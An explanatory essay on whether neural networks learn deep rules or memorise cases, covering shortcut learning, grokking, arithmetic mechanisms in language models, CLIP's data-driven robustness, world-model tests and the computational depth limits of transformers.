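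Neural networks tend to learn patterns shared by many examples before they memorise individual ones, which partly explains why they generalise even though they can memorise their training data. In 2017 Devansh Arpit and colleagues trained networks on data in which some of the labels were random. The networks' accuracy on new, correctly labelled examples first rose, then fell as they memorised the wrong labels. This fits the mathematics of linear networks, which learn stronger patterns sooner. A pattern shared by thousands of frog images is much stronger than a wrong label attached to one of them.

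Some memorisation is also necessary for good performance. Vitaly Feldman, a computer scientist, argued in 2020 that much real data consists of a long tail of rare cases. Suppose 20% of all animal photographs show one of 10,000 equally rare types, such as a particular breed of dog seen from an unusual angle. Each type then makes up one photograph in 50,000, so about 37% of the types will appear exactly once in a training set of 50,000. Those types will make up about 7% of future animal photographs, and a learner that treats every one-off example as noise may misclassify most of these photographs.

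A learner that has seen a case only once can't tell whether it is rare but genuine or a labelling mistake. To do as well as possible on the genuine cases, it has to memorise some of the mistakes too. This applies to any learner, including people. No rule gives the past tense of "go", so people have to memorise "went". A network that memorises a lot therefore isn't necessarily learning badly.

In 2025 John Morris and colleagues measured how much a language model can memorise. They trained hundreds of models, with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, first on random strings, which no rule can compress. The amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

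When trained on real text, the models stored details of particular passages until their capacity to memorize was full. With more data, they stored less about each passage and relied more on patterns that also helped with new text.

Large models are far past this point. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model, which has 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about 29 billion bits, or roughly 0.002 bits per training token. That is too little to store most of its training text word for word, though it can still store a famous speech that appears thousands of times.

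This is good evidence for Ngo's claim that a network has to find more abstract patterns to hold more of them. It does not show how abstract the patterns become, because Morris and colleagues count any pattern that helps with new text as generalisation, including which words tend to follow "of the".

### Shortcuts and shapes

In 2020, Robert Geirhos and colleagues called a common result of these tendencies "shortcut learning". A shortcut is in effect a shallow pattern that a network can use to pass the usual tests. In one of their examples, a network detected pneumonia in X-ray images from several hospitals but did much worse on images from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token that staff placed in the picture, and this helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had many more pneumonia patients than others.

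Animals also solve tasks in ways that researchers did not intend. Geirhos and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats seemed surprisingly good at telling apart the colours of a maze's walls, until the researchers realised that the rats were smelling the paint.

Researchers have studied one shortcut especially closely, which is relying on surface texture instead of overall shape. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) describes pictures that combine a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. People almost always call such a picture a cat. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, favoured the texture in 57% to 83% of cases, depending on their design. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018) concluded that networks trained to recognise objects seemed to register pieces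 of an outline but not how the pieces fit together.

The gap remains in newer work. In a study published in *iScience* in September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues compared more than 200 networks with people. They altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories, according to *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, a report by the news agency dpa-AFX. Some pictures became solid black silhouettes. Others showed only a patch of fur, or many small copies of the object, which kept its details but destroyed its outline. No network matched the human pattern of results across all conditions, and the networks consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette could identify the object.

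ABC Color's *La inteligencia artificial no es tan buena como los humanos* (2026) describes a follow-up experiment in which the team filled the outlines with small crosses. People still recognised the cats and butterflies, while most networks gave answers such as "crossword puzzle" or "chain mail". Networks trained on pictures together with text were much closer to people overall, but they lost this advantage when the overall shape was disrupted or was the only clue. One of the researchers concluded that vision models don't fully resemble people, despite training on a huge number of photographs taken by people.

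"Chain mail" is a defensible answer, because the picture contains a pattern like it and nobody has told the network to name the outline. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, a 2026 experiment, addresses part of this objection. People told to judge by shape got 87% of the pictures whose shape and texture conflicted right, while five leading networks chose the correct shape in 35% of trials and the correct texture in 27%. The networks would score only 61% even if either answer counted as correct, so they often chose something that matched neither the shape nor the texture.

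Networks did better in other studies. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, also from 2026, found that recent models matched or exceeded human accuracy overall. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) used pairs of pictures that show different objects but are made of the same patches, arranged differently, so only a model that uses the arrangement can get both right. Performance varied widely across the 86 models, and the best were transformers that had learned from unlabelled images or from images paired with text. The best networks now make some use of global shape, although people still use it more reliably.

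Researchers disagree about the cause. In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) blames the design of convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small neighbouring patches, and argues that more data won't fix it. Kayyam works for BrainChip, a chip company, and his claim covers only convolutional networks without feedback loops. But the Kempner Institute's *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step* describes research in which simple networks without feedback loops could join scattered fragments into an outline.

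Changing the training data can also change whether a network relies on shape or texture. In 2019 Geirhos and colleagues repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of many paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. When shape and texture indicated different labels, a standard convolutional network trained on the original photographs went by shape about 22% of the time, compared with about 81% for a network of the same design trained on the repainted ones.

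In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2026) instead changed what a network sees first. Newborn babies see a blurred world with little contrast, so the researchers started training with similarly degraded images and gradually improved them. They report that the network came to rely much more on shape. If fine texture is invisible early in training, the network can't learn it first. Part of the difference between human and machine vision may therefore come from what babies and networks see first.

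### From memorised sums to an exact rule

The clearest example of a network moving from memorisation to a deep pattern is called grokking. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported it in 2022. They trained small networks on arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, but with 97 numbers instead of 12. In one case, the network learned all its training examples within about 1,000 steps but did badly on held-back examples. After close to a million steps, it got nearly all of those right too.

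In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a network of this kind adds numbers. Their network added pairs of numbers on a clock with 113 positions, and it trained on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs. Its method is easier to follow on an ordinary clock.

To add 9 and 5, first turn each number into an angle. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150. Adding them gives 420 degrees, which is once round the clock plus 60, so the answer is 2. The network never handles the angles directly. It stores the sine and cosine of each one and combines them with formulas from school trigonometry:

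cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 9 and 5 these give 0.5 and 0.87, the cosine and sine of 60 degrees. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and the angle of the sum. The right answer has a difference of zero, so it gets the highest possible score, 1.

On a clock with 113 positions, the answer next to the right one would score 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's score of 1. The network therefore uses several clocks that run at different speeds. On a clock that runs 35 times as fast, neighbouring answers are about 112 degrees apart, and the wrong one scores −0.37. Only the right answer scores high on every clock, so it has the highest total when the network adds up the scores.

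The change is gradual, although accuracy alone makes it look sudden. In about the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised its training sums. From then until about pass 9,400, it built the trigonometric method but still failed on new sums because the memorised answers interfered. Over the next 4,600 passes, the memorised answers faded and accuracy on new sums rose sharply. Nanda and colleagues tracked these stages by testing the network with only the clock signals left in, and again with those signals removed.

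The main cause in this experiment was weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. A parameter stays large only if training on the examples keeps increasing it. Weight decay therefore gives the trigonometric method the advantage Gwern described, because the parameters it needs don't grow with the number of sums.

Vikrant Varma and colleagues tested this explanation in 2023. If it is right, a network that has already grokked should go back to memorising when it continues training on a small enough set of sums, because storing a few answers takes smaller weights than the general method. They found that it does. Other researchers have produced grokking without weight decay on some tasks, so weight decay can't be the only cause.

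Grokking shows that gradient descent can find a compact, exact rule that nobody programmed in. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because one rule covered every example, none of the examples contained errors, and the network trained on the same few thousand sums thousands of times. A large language model sees most passages only once or a few times, and no single rule governs them. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that a modest change to the network's design could lead it to learn a different method for the same sums.

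In 2025 Ziyue Li and colleagues looked for grokking in the pretraining of a language model with 7 billion parameters. They reported that something like it happened at different times for different groups of examples. If so, a large model may improve smoothly overall while many small transitions take place inside it. This evidence is far from enough to show that each transition ends in an exact rule.

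### How language models add

Large language models do learn to add. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues (2024) studied how models, including two versions of Llama 3, do arithmetic. They found a collection of neurons that each respond to a rough feature of the problem, rather than a single procedure. For 226 − 68, one neuron might favour answers between 150 and 180, while another favours answers that end in 8. Together, those two leave 158, 168 and 178, and further neurons narrow the choice. No neuron could do the subtraction alone, but their combined effect is usually to pick out 158.

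They also examined copies of a Pythia model saved at different points in training. Heuristics were already the main source of its correct answers early on, and the model kept adding more. They found no sign of the change seen in the small network, where an exact method took over.

Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reached a more favourable conclusion in 2025, finding that three models represent whole numbers below 100 as points on a kind of spiral. A number's place along the spiral gives its size, and its place around several circles gives features such as its last digit. The models seem to add two numbers by turning these circles, much as Nanda's network does.

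The two findings may describe the same mechanism at different scales. A neuron that favours answers ending in 8 could be getting its input from a clock with ten positions. But the small network's clocks are enough to get every sum right, while the language models combine clocks with estimates of size and still make mistakes.

Anthropic's researchers found a similar combination in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. When the model adds 36 and 59, one part estimates that the answer is in the low nineties. Another part stores the fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one, which it had presumably learned from text about arithmetic.

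Part of this is a lookup table, but a table for last digits needs only 100 entries and works for whole numbers of any length. The researchers also found the model using the same stored fact outside ordinary sums, for instance to work out the year a journal volume came out. Reuse in such a different setting is a sign of a deep pattern.

This method is limited by the accuracy of its estimate, which has to be within about 5 of the answer to choose correctly between 85, 95 and 105. For a sum near 5 billion, an estimate within 1% either way leaves 100 million possible answers, and 10 million of them end in 5. A model that writes out its working can add long numbers one column at a time, but these studies examined the answers that models give immediately, without written working.

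### Same answers, different insides

Akarsh Kumar and colleagues argued in 2025 that two networks can produce identical outputs while one has a much better internal organisation. They used networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull or a butterfly. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the variations they liked. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train others of the same design to draw the same pictures.

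The two networks produced nearly identical pictures but represented them differently. In the bred skull network, changing one parameter might open and close the mouth while the rest of the face stayed intact. The network also represented the two sides of the face as mirror images. In the network trained by gradient descent, changing a parameter usually distorted several unrelated parts at once, and the two sides were represented largely independently. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured, entangled representation. It is fractured because the network represents one idea, such as symmetry, in disconnected pieces, and entangled because it mixes things that should be separate.

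No test of the finished picture could detect the difference, but it would matter when the network had to learn something new. A network that represents a mouth as one thing can learn to draw a smile with a small change. If large models have the same problem, their coverage could look excellent even though they were worse at learning.

The experiment is striking, but the comparison favours the bred networks. Visitors to Picbreeder kept pictures whose variations were interesting, so they indirectly selected networks that varied in sensible ways. The network trained by gradient descent only had to copy one fixed picture, and being able to move the mouth would not have improved the copy. Representing mouths separately would help a network that had to draw thousands of different skulls.

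Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that this extends to large models. Some evidence, such as Claude 3 Sonnet's single pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge, goes against an extreme version of the hypothesis. The mixture of methods that models use for arithmetic fits it better.

### Why some deep patterns are hard to reach

Gradient descent favours patterns that correct a lot of the remaining error and that it can build up through small improvements. It does not directly favour shallow patterns. Many deep patterns correct a lot of error because they apply so widely, but the need to build them up through small improvements can be a more serious obstacle.

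In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed that gradient descent struggles with problems like deciding whether a picture of 20 squares, each black or white, has an odd number of black squares. The rule is simple to state, but someone who has seen 19 of the squares still has only an even chance of being right. A network that has learned to use only some of the squares therefore does no better than one that has learned nothing, and the slope of its error contains almost no information about the right answer.

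Addition is at the other extreme, because partial methods work on many sums. For the three-column network described earlier, only the 4% of random sums that it gets wrong push it towards the full rule for carrying. This may explain why language models add with many partial methods, since each one lowered the error as soon as it appeared. They may still be able to learn the full rule, because a training set with many more long carries would make it a stronger pattern.

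So how deeply a network learns a subject should depend on its training data, and the same model can learn one subject deeply and another only shallowly. Yudkowsky's case of inventing a new technology in an unexplored area looks especially hard for gradient descent, both because examples are scarce and because a half-right theory may predict no better than one that is entirely wrong.

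## Whether wider training data teaches rules or covers more cases

A model trained on wider data may do better on a test because it has learned a rule that works for cases unlike those in its training data. Or the wider data may contain something close to almost every case in the test, so that the model rarely has to go far beyond its examples. If Alice memorised so many routes that every address in town was near one of them, she would look much like Beth with her map.

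An accuracy score alone can't show whether wider training data taught a model rules or just covered more cases. To find out, researchers have to know what the training data contained, and then either remove examples similar to the test cases or choose test cases unlike anything in the training data. They have done this most thoroughly with images.

### What made CLIP robust

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a pair of networks trained on 400 million pictures and their captions. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, the other does the same for text, and training pushes the lists for a picture and its caption closer together. To label a new picture, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and chooses the closest.

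Earlier classifiers, trained on ImageNet, did worse when the test pictures differed even slightly from their training photographs. Their accuracy typically fell by about 12 percentage points on a new test set that researchers gathered by repeating ImageNet's procedure. CLIP's accuracy fell by about 6 points, and it also did much better than the earlier classifiers on sketches.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, looked for the cause. A model that is better on ordinary photographs tends to be better on everything, so they measured how far a model exceeded what its ordinary score would predict:

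effective robustness = accuracy on unusual pictures − usual accuracy of ImageNet-trained models with the same ordinary score

They then varied the features of CLIP's training separately. In one experiment, they recovered the original Flickr captions of 463,622 ImageNet photographs and trained some networks with the captions and others with category labels. When the pictures were the same, captions added no robustness. They also trained a network on a more varied collection of 15 million Flickr pictures, with almost no use of the text. It averaged 18.8% on the unusual tests, close to the 19.9% of a CLIP model trained on the same collection.

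Earlier research had shown that shrinking a training set at random lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. Fang and colleagues concluded that the variety of the training pictures was the main cause of that robustness.

Both explanations fit this result. Training on varied pictures might teach a network what makes something a dog in any style, or the 400 million pictures from the web might just include many sketches of dogs.

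### Taking the sketches away

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) started with about 200 million web pictures. For each sketch in a standard test, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet, then removed every web picture that was even more similar to the sketch. This removed 8.3 million pictures and left a collection no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet is.

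A CLIP model trained on the remaining pictures labelled 44.8% of the sketches correctly, compared with 50.2% before the removal. An ImageNet-trained model that was equally accurate on ordinary photos would get only about 14%, so close matches seemed to explain little of CLIP's advantage. But the researchers pointed out that the experiment was limited because the training data still contained other sketches. If the test included a sketch of a dog, for example, they had removed similar sketches of dogs but kept sketches of other animals.

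The next year, largely the same group published *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They built a classifier to separate photographs from "renditions" (sketches, paintings, clip art and similar pictures) and found that around 11 million renditions had survived the 2023 removal. They removed these too, then trained one CLIP model on 57 million photographs and another on 57 million random web pictures.

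The two models did about equally well on photographs. On renditions, the model trained only on photographs got 17.8% right and the other got 39.6%. When the researchers replaced 13 million of the photographs with renditions, accuracy on renditions rose to 40.8%. The model trained only on photographs did worse by a similar proportion whether it was trained on 4 million photographs or 57 million, so adding more photographs would probably not have closed the gap.

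This overturns much of the 2023 conclusion. CLIP is good at sketches largely because its training data included sketches. But removing every rendition from that data also removes most of the variety in style that was supposed to teach the network a rule.

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects. They trained CLIP models on datasets of about the same size that all included photographs of certain things but otherwise differed, then tested the models on sketches of those things.

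| Training pictures | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs, paintings, clip art and other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same styles, plus sketches of unrelated things | 36.9% |
| The same styles, plus sketches of the things in the test | 44.3% |

The other styles alone closed about 43% of the gap between the first row and the last, and adding sketches of unrelated things raised that to about 70%. So training on varied styles taught the network something that carried over to a style it had never seen, but examples of the exact combination in the test still helped a great deal.

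In another version, the training set included sketches of some of the possible answers, but none of the things shown in the test. Accuracy was 28.1%, slightly lower than with no sketches in training. The network may have learned a shortcut, which was to assume that any sketch shows something it had already seen sketched.

Variety in the training data also didn't help with very rough doodles. Kempf and colleagues found that where generalisation worked, the networks' middle layers used many of the same features for different styles. Doodles shared few of these features with the other styles.

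### How often a thing has to appear

Besides recognizing familiar things in a new style, such as sketches, a model has to handle things that are rare in any style. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts, such as animals, objects and activities, appeared in five collections of pictures and captions. They compared these counts with the performance of 34 models, some that label pictures and others that generate them.

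Performance rose by roughly equal amounts each time the number of examples was multiplied by ten:

performance = a + b × log₁₀(number of examples)

If a model gains 10 points when the number of pictures of a bird rises from 100 to 1,000, it needs 10,000 pictures for the next 10 points and 100,000 for the 10 after that. This pattern remained when the researchers repeated the analysis after removing 50 million training pictures that resembled the tests, and again with models trained entirely on artificial pictures.

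More than two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare. Udandarao and colleagues collected new pictures of 290 of the rarest, including the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, and tested 40 CLIP models on them. Accuracy was up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet. Among the larger models, however, the gap narrowed as accuracy improved, and each extra point on ImageNet went with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts.

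The study is strong evidence that wider training data covers more cases, but only for names and appearances, which these models learn slowly. No one can work out what a tropical kingbird looks like from a general rule, so a person who has never seen or read about one would fail too. The study doesn't show whether a model that has learned to reason about one subject needs thousands of examples before it can reason about another.

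### When storing answers gives way to a method

Researchers can control more exactly what is unfamiliar to a model when they create the data themselves. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used a problem that resembles working out prices from receipts. Many shops sell the same eight goods, each at its own prices. A receipt shows how much of each good a customer bought and the total. The task is to predict the total on the next receipt from earlier receipts from the same shop.

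In the experiment, the prices and quantities were random numbers that could be negative, and each total included a random error:

total = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈ + error

The x's are the quantities and the w's are the shop's hidden prices. A small transformer, the type of network behind language models, took up to 16 receipts from one shop at a time as input. The researchers varied the number of shops in the training data and then tested the network on new shops.

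The network could do this by storing every training shop's price list. It would check each list against the receipts it had seen, then average the lists, giving each the weight

weight = e^(−S ÷ 0.5)

where S is the sum of the squared errors in the list's predictions. A list that is wrong by 1 on each of three receipts has a weight of about 0.0025, while a list that fits exactly has a weight of 1. Nothing can do better than this on the training shops. On a new shop it does badly unless the prices happen to resemble a stored list.

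Alternatively, the network could work out the prices from the receipts alone, by finding the prices that make this quantity as small as possible:

S + 0.25 × (sum of the squared prices)

The second part keeps the estimates from becoming extreme when there are too few receipts to determine them. Statisticians call this ridge regression. It is the best method for new shops and needs no stored lists.

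With up to about 64 training shops, the network behaved as if it had stored the shops' lists. With more shops, it increasingly outperformed that method on new shops. For the main network, the effect of adding receipts from the same shops changed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 shops. The extra receipts made the network behave more like the stored lists below the threshold and more like ridge regression above it. Above the threshold, it also came close to the best possible performance on new shops.

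The network therefore switched to the general method even though stored lists would have lowered its training error further. The number of different shops caused the switch, not a lack of practice on each one. The network trained on 128 million sets of receipts, which is nearly 4,000 per shop at the upper end of the threshold.

Larger networks needed more shops before they switched. Stronger weight decay, which also helps cause grokking, reduced the number they needed. Both findings fit Gwern's explanation of why networks memorise first and generalise later.

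This is the clearest evidence that wider data can teach a rule. But every new shop followed the same kind of rule as the training shops, with prices drawn in the same random way. The experiment gives no reason to expect that the network could have handled a shop that gave a discount for buying two goods together. Nobody knows how many different tasks a collection of web text contains, or how many would be enough for most of them.

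### Recombining familiar words

A person who learns a new verb, such as "to photobomb", can immediately understand "photobomb twice" or "photobomb slowly". In 1988 the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks lacked this ability to recombine parts systematically. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported a way to train a network to do so.

In one study, people learned small invented languages in which, for example, "dax" meant a red circle, "lug" meant a blue one, and adding "fep" after either word meant drawing that circle three times. Someone who has seen that "dax fep" means three red circles should be able to work out that "lug fep" means three blue ones. Other words changed the order of circles or placed one between two others. After studying a few examples, people gave the right answer to new combinations about four times in five.

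Lake and Baroni trained a transformer on 100,000 such languages. Word meanings changed from one language to the next, so the network could not rely on memorising that "dax" was red and had to work out each language from the examples it was given. It then did about as well as people on new languages and made some of the same mistakes, such as assuming that each word stood for exactly one circle.

As in the receipts experiment, variety made memorised answers useless and left a general method as the best way to lower the error. But on a separate test where the network had to turn commands into sequences of actions, it failed completely when the right answer was longer than any in its training data, although it could use a new word in familiar kinds of command almost perfectly.

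The experiment counters the claim that a standard network can't learn to recombine parts. But Lake and Baroni designed the training to teach this skill, so the result doesn't show that networks learn it well from ordinary text.

### What a language model draws on

One way to test whether a large language model is applying a rule or relying on similar cases it has seen is to find out which training documents led to its answer. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Laura Ruis and colleagues did this for two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They estimated how giving each of five million documents slightly more weight in training would change the probability of each answer.

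Some of the questions were factual, and others required simple mathematics, such as finding the slope of a line between two points. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer. For mathematical questions, they almost never did, even when the answer appeared elsewhere among the five million documents. Instead, they often showed how to solve that kind of problem, for example with a formula or computer code.

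Documents that influenced a model's answer to one slope question also tended to influence its answers to slope questions with different numbers. This overlap was much weaker for factual questions. We would expect this if the models had learned a reusable procedure for slopes but stored each fact separately.

The study's method only approximates a document's effect, and five million documents are a small sample of what such models are trained on. The mathematics was also elementary, and many web pages explain how to find a slope. The study supports a position between the two explanations, in which the models didn't need the answer in their training data but may well have needed the procedure for finding it.

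Training experiments also suggest that procedures can carry over between subjects. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trained language models on abstract, structured data before showing them any ordinary text. This improved what they later learned from language, computer code and mathematics. The abstract data contained no facts about the world, so what the models learned from it must have been a way of handling information.

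### A puzzle that is too easy

These experiments mostly test whether a model can handle new cases. To find out whether it has a world model, researchers also look for places where its good performance suddenly stops. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) gives an unusually clear example, using the puzzle in which 15 numbered tiles are slid into order on a four-by-four grid.

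Bhatia wrote each puzzle as a sentence. The first 16 symbols give the starting position of the tiles and the empty square. Each later symbol names the tile that moves, and a full stop marks the end. He generated a million random starting positions, had a conventional program solve them, and trained a small model of the same type as ChatGPT to predict the next symbol.

The model then solved 99.9% of new random puzzles. In 2,996 out of 3,000 it made exactly the moves the program would have made. It can't have memorised the solutions, since the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible arrangements and its training data covered a million of them.

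Bhatia then gave the model a puzzle that was one move from being solved. It made several wrong moves, then tried to move a tile that was stuck. It failed in the same way on a puzzle that was already solved. The model had assigned its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

Only about one in three million random puzzles is within 20 moves of the solution, so the model's million starting positions probably included none. People usually start with easy puzzles, and they would find the ones this close to the solution the easiest of all.

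But the model's training did include plenty of nearly solved boards, because each of its million training solutions passed through a position one move from the end. These boards came after a long series of moves and were never, or almost never, written out at the start. If the model had kept track of the board itself, this history would not have mattered, because the same position needs the same next move however it was reached.

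The model had therefore learned a method much better than a list of answers, but not a complete rule for the puzzle. The method worked across the enormous range of positions that random shuffling produces and failed outside that range. Adding easy puzzles to the training data would probably fix this failure, but that would not show that the model had begun to track the board, since it might have learned a separate response to easy starts.

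### A street map with impossible roads

In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues turned this idea into two general tests. If two different histories lead to the same situation, a model should accept the same continuations after both. If they lead to different situations, the model should identify continuations that are possible after only one of them.

They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between points in Manhattan. One model learned from the shortest routes between real taxi pickup and drop-off points. Given a new pair of points, it nearly always produced a valid route. But it did badly on both tests, often treating the same junction differently depending on how the taxi had reached it.

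Checking individual turns would not have revealed this. On a grid of streets, going straight is usually allowed, so a model can avoid most illegal turns without tracking its exact location.

Vafa and colleagues also worked out which street map of Manhattan would best fit the model's routes. Although the model had learned good routes, it hadn't learned a coherent map. The reconstructed map had many streets that don't exist, some at impossible angles and some passing over other streets.

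They then forced the model to take detours, which is close to closing a road on Alice. At each junction, they replaced the model's choice with another legal turn with a small probability. When that probability was 1%, the model completed about two-thirds of its trips, down from nearly 100%. At 10%, it completed very few.

A model trained on random wanderings through the same streets handled detours far better and came closer to a correct map. Random wanderings include every kind of turn, while shortest routes contain no examples of what to do after a wrong one. Wider data brought the model closer to a rule here, although that model was also trained on many more trips.

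### Othello again

Othello-GPT, the network whose activity let researchers work out the state of the board, shows the same effect. Li and colleagues trained one version on championship games and another on random legal games. The championship version chose an illegal move about 5% of the time, and the random version about 0.01%. In Vafa and colleagues' tests, the random version did very well, but the championship version often failed to treat different sequences of moves as equivalent when they led to the same board.

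Good players avoid most legal moves, so a network trained on their games sees a narrow part of the game. But there were also about 20 million random games, compared with around 140,000 championship games. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from variety and how much from the number of games.

In 2025 Vafa and colleagues took networks that had learned to predict Othello moves and trained them briefly to report the board. When the networks got the board wrong, the wrong board often allowed the same next moves as the real one. The networks had apparently organised positions partly by which moves were legal, since that was all their original training required. This is consistent with the earlier success in reading the board from a network's activity, because a network can contain information without relying on it when it learns a new task.

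### Orbits without gravity

The 2025 work also included a test from physics. Johannes Kepler described the shapes and speeds of planetary orbits in the early seventeenth century. Decades later, Isaac Newton explained them with a single law for the force between two bodies:

force = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Kepler's laws are enough to predict a planet's path, but Newton's also apply to a falling apple or a rocket on its way to the moon.

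Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the paths of planets in millions of simulated solar systems, and it predicted new paths extremely accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the force acting on a planet. This should be easy for a model that had learned Newton's law, but it did poorly. When they searched for a formula that matched its answers, they got a complicated one with no physical meaning, and a different one for each group of solar systems.

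The failure is less serious than it may sound, because the original training included nothing about force, and an accurate model of ellipses captures a deep pattern by most standards. Still, the model had not found the single law that all the orbits followed. The formulas suggest that it used different approximations for different kinds of solar system.

Ziming Liu and colleagues replied in 2026 that the network's setup was partly the cause. They had the network predict positions as continuous numbers and trained it with slightly inaccurate past positions, so it learned to correct small errors. It then fitted ellipses, much as Kepler did. When they also limited its input to the most recent positions, it could no longer fit a whole ellipse, and its internal activity came to represent Newton's gravitational force.

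This shows that gradient descent can find the deeper law, but accurate prediction alone didn't lead the network to it. The researchers knew which law they wanted and chose restrictions that favoured it, which nobody could do for an undiscovered law.

### From small models to large ones

The receipt, language, puzzle, taxi and orbit experiments all used fairly small networks trained on one kind of task. They show what gradient descent can do, and they are valuable because the researchers knew exactly what was in the training data. A large language model may have a more coherent map of Manhattan than the taxi network, because it was trained on street names, travel guides and accounts of detours as well as routes.

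In several of these experiments, more varied training brought networks closer to a rule, which gives some support to the view that wider data can teach rules. But variety helped when the training examples varied in the same way the test did. A million random puzzles vary in almost every way except difficulty, and the model failed when the difficulty changed. A much wider training set will have fewer gaps of this kind, though the remaining ones will be harder to find.

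Vafa and colleagues also gave some of their tests to large models. In 2024 they gave several, including GPT-4, simple puzzles about who sits where. The models often answered correctly when the clues left only one possibility, but were much less reliable at recognising when two sets of clues meant the same thing. In 2025 they gave OpenAI's o3 and two other leading models the orbits along with a few values of the force. The models' predictions for the other values didn't follow Newton's law, even though the law had certainly appeared many times in each model's training data.

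More recent models have shown a similar weakness in unfamiliar games. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 at ARC-AGI-3, a 2026 set of games without instructions. In one game, Opus found within six steps that one control turned a container and another poured paint, but it never worked out that copying the picture it was shown required lining up the container before pouring. Both models also mistook new games for well-known ones such as Tetris, and GPT-5.5 treated a game about combinations of keys as Breakout.

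Both scored below 1%, but models improved quickly. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra had reached 62.7% under its standard conditions. This may be because Astra forms better world models or because its training included more games like these. To find out, researchers would have to remove the similar games from the training data and retrain the model, as Mayilvahanan's group did with sketches.

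## Depth of computation in networks and in brains

Even with ideal training data, a network can only learn what its design lets it compute. A language model has a fixed number of layers, and some critics think this makes the design too shallow for general reasoning.

### One pass through the layers

A transformer works on all the tokens in its input at the same time, one layer after another. What layer 7 computes for one token can affect a later token in layer 8, but it can't affect any token in layer 4. A longer prompt adds parallel work but no sequential steps, so the number of layers fixes the serial depth of a pass.

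Suppose someone shuffles five cups with a thousand swaps, and a model has to output each cup's final position. A person would follow the swaps one at a time, which takes a thousand steps. An 80-layer model can't do a thousand steps in sequence in one pass, but it could merge the first and second swaps into one rearrangement, the third and fourth into another, and so on, then keep merging the results in pairs. Ten rounds are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

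If each round took two layers, 80 layers would be enough for about a trillion (2⁴⁰) swaps. Bingbin Liu and colleagues found in 2022 that transformers learn shortcuts for problems like this, but that the shortcuts are brittle on sequences unlike those in training. So for tracking cups, the number of layers matters less than whether the network learns a reliable method.

### What a single pass can't compute

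Some problems have no known shortcut. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) compares transformers with a simple kind of electronic circuit. Each gate in the circuit outputs 1 if at least a certain number of its inputs are 1. The number of gates can grow with the length of the input, but no faster than a fixed power of that length, and the circuit's depth must stay the same. Such circuits can solve a class of problems called TC⁰, which includes adding, multiplying and sorting.

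Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer answering in a single pass can't solve any problem outside TC⁰. They assumed that the number of bits in each internal value grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, which is reasonable for real models, since they use 16 or 32 bits. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) later proved the same limit for transformers with far more precision than any practical model has.

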